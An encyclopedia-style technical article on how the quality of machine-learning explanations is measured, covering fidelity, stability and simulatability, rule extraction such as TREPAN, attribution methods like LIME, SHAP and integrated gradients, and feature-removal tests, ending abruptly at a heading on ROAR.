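# Quantitative measures of explanation quality in machine learning

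## Explanations and the properties that are measured

Quantitative measures of explanation quality are numerical tests of the explanations that accompany machine-learning models. Many models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so since the 1990s researchers have written programs that produce simpler accounts of them, such as a few rules, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a sentence. This field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its researchers have often judged explanations by looking at a few and deciding whether they made sense, and quantitative measures replace that judgment with a number. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Unifying VXAI*, collecting 362 publications that introduce or use such measures and sorting them into 41 groups. Much of the work concerns three properties: fidelity (whether the explanation matches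 the model), stability (whether it stays the same when nothing relevant changes) and simulatability (whether it helps people predict what the model will do).

A trained model is a function whose adjustable numbers have been tuned on a set of examples. Its input is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the entries in a patient's record. A classifier returns a prediction score for each class, usually a probability, such as 0.92 for "flu" and 0.08 for "not flu". Anyone with access to the trained model can give it any input, even one that would not occur in practice, such as a patient record with the headache deleted, and read the scores. A deliberate change of this kind is called a perturbation, and a large share of the measures depend on perturbations.

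### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The attribution assigns weights to sneezing and headache, which count toward the prediction, and to the absence of fatigue, which counts against it. When the features are pixels, colouring the image by these numbers produces a saliency map, or heatmap.

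A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates a complicated one, either everywhere or only near one input. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that surrogates make their own predictions, while lists of attributions do not. An evaluator can therefore count how often a surrogate's predictions agree with the original model's. To score attributions in this way, the evaluator first needs a rule for turning them into predictions, such as keeping the top-ranked features, blanking out the rest and running the model again. The score can depend heavily on the choices in that rule, including the value that replaces the blanked-out features, which many papers call a baseline.

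For text, the explanation may be a rationale, meaning a few words of the input selected as the basis for the prediction, or a new sentence written by a language model. Written sentences need particular care because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing text, but nothing in that training makes the text reflect what the model did.

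### Five attribution methods

Five methods supply most of the attributions that researchers put to the test.

The oldest idea is to use gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model. If the score for a class is $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where $I$ is the image written as a list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the derivatives $\partial S/\partial I$ at that image as its weights. A pixel therefore gets a high value if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

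Slopes mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a replacement value $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input:

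$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face made that probability drop sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

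Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which switches off random subsets of an input's words or image patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model with few features to the resulting scores. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The linear model's coefficients serve as attributions, so LIME produces both a feature attribution and a small local surrogate.

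*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average prediction and adds features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the expected prediction once its value is known. When features interact, the credit depends on the order in which they are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players. They add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its average prediction. Computing them exactly is rarely practical, so the software approximates them.

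Two of these methods can disagree without either being in error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 3)$ and replacement values $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be added assigns one half to each, because the output changes only when the second feature is added. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

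### The missing correct answer

An evaluator can measure how good a classifier is by comparing its outputs with the correct labels. Explanations have no such labels because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Inspecting an explanation more closely also doesn't help much in judging whether it is accurate. Suppose the heatmap for a picture of a horse highlights a patch of sky. The model may rely on the sky, in which case the heatmap is accurate, or the model may be sound and the explainer faulty. A sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, since a faulty explainer applied to a faulty model can produce one by accident. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explainer, and a viewer who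 judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

Sundararajan and colleagues add a third possible source of error, the test itself. If scrambling the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the cause may be that those pixels mattered, or that the training data contained no scrambled images. They could not think of an empirical test that separated these causes, so they turned to axioms, such as the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

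Most of the field has kept testing, but indirectly. Each measure takes some consequence that a good explanation ought to have and checks for it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these consequences back to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This licenses an evaluator to score an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs.
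- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations for near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs should then be alike.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Tests that delete the top-ranked words and watch the score lean on this.

Any of these assumptions can be false for a particular model. The $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example violates the independence assumption because neither number contributes anything without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that assumption. One counterexample shows that a method is sometimes unfaithful, but showing that it never is would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Since any explanation simpler than its model loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful in some cases, and they argue for measuring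 degrees of faithfulness instead of declaring methods faithful or not.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its accuracy on horses was excellent, but the heatmaps for its horse predictions were brightest over a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the image-recognition challenge had missed the watermarks for years.

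When the researchers then cut the tag out of the images, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They also tested a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection. Its heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a network uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

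Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. For the tag-reading classifier, a heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful even though it looks absurd. A heatmap that highlighted the horse would look right but be false. Researchers have evaluated heatmaps by drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside it. With a box around the horse, this method would score the false heatmap higher.

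Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could recognize errors by the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show what the model had relied on.

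The two properties can still occur together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored language models' written explanations on both, using GPT-4o to judge plausibility, and found a positive correlation on two datasets in a limited sample. This offers some reassurance about models in general, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular explanation is an exception.

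### Fidelity, stability and simulatability

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is measured differently for each form of explanation. For a surrogate, it can be the percentage of inputs on which the surrogate agrees with the model, so a decision tree that gives the same answer as a neural network on 930 of 1,000 inputs has a fidelity of 93%. For attributions, the usual check is whether changing the highly ranked features affects the model's score more than changing the others.

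Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the explainer runs again. Subhash and colleagues argue that stability under small input changes matters because people assume that an explanation for one input also applies to others that look the same to them. LIME's explanations can change between runs because its samples are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. More stability is not always better. A program that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless, and if a model's output changes sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too.

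Simulatability is how well a person or another model, given the explanation, can predict the model's outputs, including the wrong ones. The predictor may have to forecast the output for a given input or work out which change to the input would alter the output.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed dividing evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Much of the later literature has adopted this division.

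Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter checks whether doctors diagnose better with it, ideally against a comparison group given explanations written by people. This is the most direct evidence available, but collecting it is slow and expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an explanation. Experimenters can recruit more lay participants for less money, and can control conditions such as time pressure.

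Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed formula as a proxy for explanation quality, without human participants. Most fidelity and stability scores are of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation in question. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that practice is heavily skewed toward functionally-grounded evaluation.

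### Inconsistent names

Papers do not use the names of these properties consistently. Subhash and colleagues, who collected the mathematical definitions and rewrote them in a common notation, found that the same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another, and fidelity in a third. The same name can also refer to different properties. Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the requirement that a feature receive some attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. In Subhash and colleagues' review, "sensitivity" is how much an explanation changes when the input does, and less of it is usually better. "Completeness" also has more than one meaning. For integrated gradients, it means that the attributions add up to the change in the score, while in work on explanations built from higher-level concepts, it has meant that the concepts include everything the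 prediction needs.

Evaluation is difficult partly because a property is distinct from the metrics used to measure it. Fidelity is a property, and the drop in score after deleting the ten top-ranked words is one of many metrics meant to measure it. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that metrics for the same property can lead to different conclusions. They propose that every new metric come with a card stating which property it is meant to measure, what it assumes, how an explanation method could score well without being any better, and where the metric is known to fail.

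## Agreement between extracted rules and neural networks, 1990s onward

The first numerical measures of explanation quality came from rule extraction. In the early 1990s, neural networks often classified better than programs that learn readable rules, but nobody could tell from a network's connection weights what it had learned. Researchers therefore wrote programs that turn a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree. Some of these programs derive rules for each unit inside the network and combine them, while others use only the network's inputs and outputs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces rule extraction back to a routine that Gallant published in 1988.

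Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging the results, and these became the field's usual framework. Zhou describes them as follows:

- Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the rate of agreement between the rules and the network on the test examples, right or wrong.
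- Consistency holds if rules from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

If $h(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ the rules' answer, then over a test set $X$

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\right], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq h(x)\right].$$

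The two formulas differ by a single symbol, but the scores can be far apart. Suppose a network and two sets of rules each answer ten yes-or-no cases:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Rules A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
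| Rules B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The network gets cases 5 and 10 wrong. Rules A make the same two mistakes, while rules B get cases 1 and 6 wrong instead. Both sets of rules are 80% accurate, but A has a fidelity of 100% and B only 60%.

The accuracies of the rules and the network set upper and lower limits on fidelity. The two disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, so rules with 70% accuracy can match a network with 95% accuracy on at most 75% of inputs. With only two classes, two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of inputs, even if neither was built to imitate the other, so a fidelity of 80% would be no evidence of imitation.

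### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests, and the branch where the input ends up determines its class. Ordinary tree-building programs divide a fixed set of labelled examples at every test, so they have very few left for choosing the lowest tests. TREPAN gets its labels from the network, so it can obtain more labelled examples whenever it needs them.

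To choose a test at a node in the tree, TREPAN collects the conditions that an input must meet to reach that node. It then generates inputs that meet them, drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real or generated inputs before choosing each test. The tests can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", so one test can replace several.

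Fidelity also guides the growth of the tree. TREPAN always expands the node $n$ (a point in the tree) with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and already agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one first. A branch ends once the network almost certainly assigns a single class to everything there, and Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

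Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data, on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN | Symbols in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
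|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant.

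On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the correct answers slightly more often than with the network it was supposed to describe. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 3 percentage points more accurate, so only the network was right on 8.65% of all examples and only the tree was right on 5.65%. The network's error rate was 9.4%, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives more than 80% for the voting task, so the voting tree was much more useful for learning where the network goes wrong.

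C4.5 builds a tree without querying the network, but given the tree's accuracy on the promoters data, it must have agreed with the network on at least 75% of the examples. Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity only for TREPAN, so it isn't clear how much of its 85.7% came from querying the network.

Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used size instead, counting both the tests in a tree and the symbols in those tests. The two counts can rank trees differently. On the promoter dataset, TREPAN's tree has fewer tests than C4.5's but about twice as many symbols, because an "at least $m$ of $n$" test lists $n$ conditions. Neither count measures whether people find one such test easier to follow than several simple ones, and the experiments had no human participants.

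TREPAN needs only a network's outputs, so it also works on other kinds of model. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, applied it to groups of networks that vote and to networks that forecast exchange rates or control elevators.

### The conflict between fidelity and accuracy

Zhou argued that accuracy and fidelity, two criteria in the framework of Andrews and colleagues, can conflict. When the network gets an example wrong, correcting the rules on that example raises their accuracy but lowers their fidelity to the network. In the table of ten cases, correcting rules A on case 5 would raise their accuracy from 80% to 90% and lower their fidelity from 100% to 90%.

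Fidelity and accuracy had already conflicted in practice. An earlier algorithm by Zhou and two colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. They did not say which was preferable. Several other groups had found that their rules generalised better than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

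Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. In his view, those who want an accurate classifier that people can read, and use the network only as a tool for obtaining it, should ignore fidelity. Those who want to understand how a particular network behaves should ignore accuracy. For them, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign because they misdescribe it. Explainable AI mostly has the second goal, so a surrogate's accuracy on the true labels is weak evidence that it explains the model. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, so for a network with 99% accuracy, this affects at most 1% of inputs.

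### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Researchers soon applied the same measures to networks that process sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after each symbol. The natural surrogate for such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, an automaton with four states can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. Three of the states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have already appeared. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2005) reviewed this work, which dates from the early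 1990s, and described its aim as finding models that mimic the network to a satisfactory degree while being more transparent.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each of the network's $N$ state values into $q$ equal intervals, which splits the state space into $q^N$ boxes. Starting from the initial state, their program feeds in symbols, records which box the network moves to, and treats each visited box as a state of an automaton. A standard procedure then merges redundant states. Different values of $q$ can give different automata. If several classify every training string correctly, Omlin and Giles recommended choosing the smallest.

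They tested this on a randomly generated language that a ten-state automaton can recognise, training 25 networks on each of five training sets. With the largest training set, of 1,000 strings, the average error rates were:

| Test strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1 to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
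| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

These errors were measured against the original language, so in Zhou's terms the experiment tested accuracy rather than fidelity. The smallest automaton was almost perfect on the longest strings and the network was not, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4.5% of them. With 300 training strings, they must have disagreed on at least 13%. By Zhou's argument, Omlin and Giles had found a good way to learn a language using a network, but the automaton they preferred did not reproduce the network's growing unreliability on long strings.

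*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a program that proposes an automaton, searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to improve the automaton. For networks trained on random ten-state languages, the extracted automata usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on an average of 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols.

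When Weiss and colleagues applied the older method of Omlin and Giles to the same networks, it ran out of time after building automata that often had more than 60,000 states. These incomplete automata could classify almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, although they often agreed with the networks on more than 99% of the strings they could classify. An agreement rate therefore means little without the share of inputs that the surrogate can classify.

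### Which strings are sampled

Fidelity is an average over a set of inputs, and for sequences that set is hard to choose. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 binary symbols, so a test can cover only a tiny sample. If a network and an automaton disagree on one string in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 strings has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. The score also depends on the lengths of the strings tested. Half of all binary strings of 1 to 15 symbols have exactly 15, so a score over the whole set mostly reflects the longest strings. A score over short strings would miss the errors that Omlin and Giles saw at 100 symbols.

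A more serious difficulty arises when random strings almost never reveal a disagreement. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses in strings that could also contain any of the 26 letters. Most symbols in a random string are letters, and a random string with deeply nested parentheses is almost never balanced, so an automaton that handles only shallow nesting agrees with the network on nearly every random string. When the extraction program looked for disagreements by random sampling, its automata stopped improving once they handled parentheses nested two or three deep. They agreed with the networks on only 87% and 94% of the training strings, about half of which were balanced. A search guided by the network's internal states reached a depth of eight and 99.98% agreement in the same time.

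The guided search also found mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no disagreement in 400 seconds beyond an example supplied at the start. A score on the original test set would not have revealed this error either, because the network and a correct automaton would classify all of those strings identically.

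### Local agreement in LIME

TREPAN and the automata are global surrogates, which means that a single tree or automaton has to imitate the network on every input. For a large image or text model, a surrogate that did this well would probably be too big to read. LIME asks for agreement only near the one input whose prediction needs explaining. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the simple surrogate and $x$ the input, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

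$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum runs over the altered copies $z$, which $\pi_x$ weights by their distance $D$ from the original. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words the surrogate may use. Suppose the surrogate's score is off by 0.1 on a close copy with weight 0.9 and by 0.5 on a distant copy with weight 0.1. The loss is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.034$. Without weights it would be 0.26, and almost all of it would come from the distant copy.

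The loss measures a gap between scores, so it is finer than a count of matching answers. It also depends on $\sigma$, which sets the size of the neighborhood, and on how the copies are made. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, note that evaluators compute a surrogate's fidelity on the instances used to train it. This test is more lenient than TREPAN's, which used examples held back from training.

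A surrogate can have a low loss without identifying the features the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues tested for this separately, using interpretable models. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with each model using at most ten words for any one review. They measured the fraction of those words that appeared in the explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time according to its effect on the prediction, did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

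This comes closer to a correct answer than any agreement rate does, but it is possible only for models that people can understand without an explanation. Assuming that LIME does equally well on deep networks is an extrapolation, which is one reason other researchers tested fidelity on those networks by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest.

### A rule extractor for time series

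Rule extraction continued alongside these newer methods, with much the same scores. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, extracted decision trees from networks that classify time series. Their program finds simple events in each series (rises, falls, local peaks and local troughs). It clusters similar events, for instance by timing and size, and counts how many events from each cluster a series contains. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts.

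They evaluated the trees by accuracy, fidelity, complexity (the tree's depth and number of nodes) and robustness. Robustness is the share of inputs on which the tree's answer stays the same after a small perturbation that does not change the network's answer. The four datasets were heartbeats (ECG200), hand movements (GunPoint) and two sets of engine noise (FordA and FordB). For a convolutional network, the averages were:

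| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Nodes | Depth | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10 | 3 | 0.78 |
| GunPoint | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 12 | 4 | 0.64 |
| FordA | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 42 | 8 | 0.76 |
| FordB | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |

A second network, which added a recurrent component, gave similar results.

Mekonnen and colleagues interpret the robustness scores as a sign of resilience, at least outside GunPoint, but the scores are low for a surrogate. A score of 0.76 means that the tree's answer changed in about a quarter of the cases where a perturbation left the network's answer unchanged. In each of those cases, the tree must disagree with the network on either the original series or the perturbed one, so these are also failures of fidelity.

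In the GunPoint row, the reported fidelity of 0.88 is inconsistent with the reported accuracies. A tree with an accuracy of 0.74 and a network with an accuracy of 0.99 can agree on at most 75% of the same inputs, so the three figures must come from different sets of series. The fidelity figure may include series on which the tree was trained, which would inflate it. The samples were also small. Of GunPoint's 200 series, 50 were used to test the network, and only about 15 of those were used to test the tree.

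The number of nodes is also a poor measure of how readable these trees are. One published rule for ECG200 assigns a heartbeat to the normal class if "increases from time 70 to 71" is greater than 12.5. The 12.5 refers to a count of rises in a cluster, and the times describe the cluster's centre, so a reader must know how the clustering works to understand even a one-line rule. Mekonnen and colleagues left an evaluation with human participants for future work.

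## Removing the features an explanation ranks highest, 2015 onward

Attributions rank features but, unlike extracted rules, make no predictions to compare with the model's. The most widely used way to measure the fidelity of attributions is now to remove the top-ranked features and record how far the model's score falls.

### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the idea into a procedure for photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by attribution. Starting with the most relevant, they overwrote one square after another with random pixel values and recorded the classifier's score after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and $L$ is the total number of steps, the area over the perturbation curve is

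$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. A large area means that the score fell early, as it should if the top-ranked squares matter most.

They tested three methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. The first method used gradients. The second, deconvolution, sends a signal backwards through the network and discards negative evidence. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also works backwards, but it divides the output score among the neurons of each layer so that the total stays the same. For each image they overwrote 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, with random values, and repeated this ten times to even out the effect of those values. As a control, they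 also overwrote squares in random order.

LRP had the largest area on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Samek and his four co-authors had all helped to develop LRP, although the test does not use LRP's rules. Gradients came last. They did worse than the random control on SUN397 but better than it on MIT Places, at least over the early steps. Both collections were tested with the same classifier, which had been trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 images being less similar to that training data.

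The area also depends on the images and the model. In a cluttered scene there is evidence almost everywhere, so removing random squares lowers the model's score nearly as much as removing the top-ranked ones. When Samek and colleagues trained a network on small images, the area rose along with the network's accuracy. Areas are therefore only comparable between explanations of the same model on the same images.

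### A worked example

The function $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ outputs 5 when all three features equal 1, and removing a feature here means setting it to 0.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Order $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |

These are the best and worst possible results. A random ranking would score 2.83 on average, the mean over all six orders. An explanation that scored 2.9 would be barely better than a random ranking, even though 2.9 is most of the way from zero to the maximum.

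The test uses only the order of the features, not the sizes of their attributions. For this function, integrated gradients with a replacement value of 0 gives the attributions $(3, 1, 1)$, while plain gradients give $(3, 2, 2)$. Both rank $x_1$ first and tie the other two, so both score 3.25, even though the second set adds up to 7, more than the whole output. Attributions of $(100, 1, 1)$ would also score 3.25.

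Telling these apart requires testing the values themselves, as the later measure called infidelity does. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested them on models built as sums of known parts. Their method adds up the attributions of features that interact and compares the total with the interaction's true contribution. Here the product $2x_2x_3$ contributes 2, which matches $1 + 1$ but not $2 + 2$. Across 2,000 artificial models, the errors of all five explainers they tested, including LIME and SHAP, grew as the models contained more interactions. The comparison is exact, but it requires knowing the model's additive structure, which is unavailable for most deep networks.

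### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two variants that are now common. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, until none are left, so a low score is good. In the worked example the outputs are 5, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.75, which is 5 minus the mean drop of 3.25. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as sharp pixels are restored to a heavily blurred copy of the image, most important first, so a high score is good.

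Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for the two tests. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a blurred image to avoid sharp outlines, since the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

They used the tests to evaluate their own explainer, also called RISE, which shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's score for each copy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with a network called ResNet-50, the results were:

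| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers. The methods ranked in the same order on a second network. RISE had some advantage in the deletion test, which blacks out pixels, because it builds its heatmaps from the model's responses to darkened pixels.

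Deletion and insertion scores do not always agree. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps score better on deletion, while spread-out ones score better on insertion because they bring in more secondary evidence early on. This would explain why, in that paper's tests, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied both tests to time series, starting insertion from a series of mean values, though the choice of replacement value also causes problems for time series.

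### Off-distribution inputs

The main objection to removal tests is that the model's score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. This concern led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

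Removing features can give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, with all 12 uninformative ones first. The original model's accuracy still fell quickly, as it would have under a good ranking. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

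### ROAR

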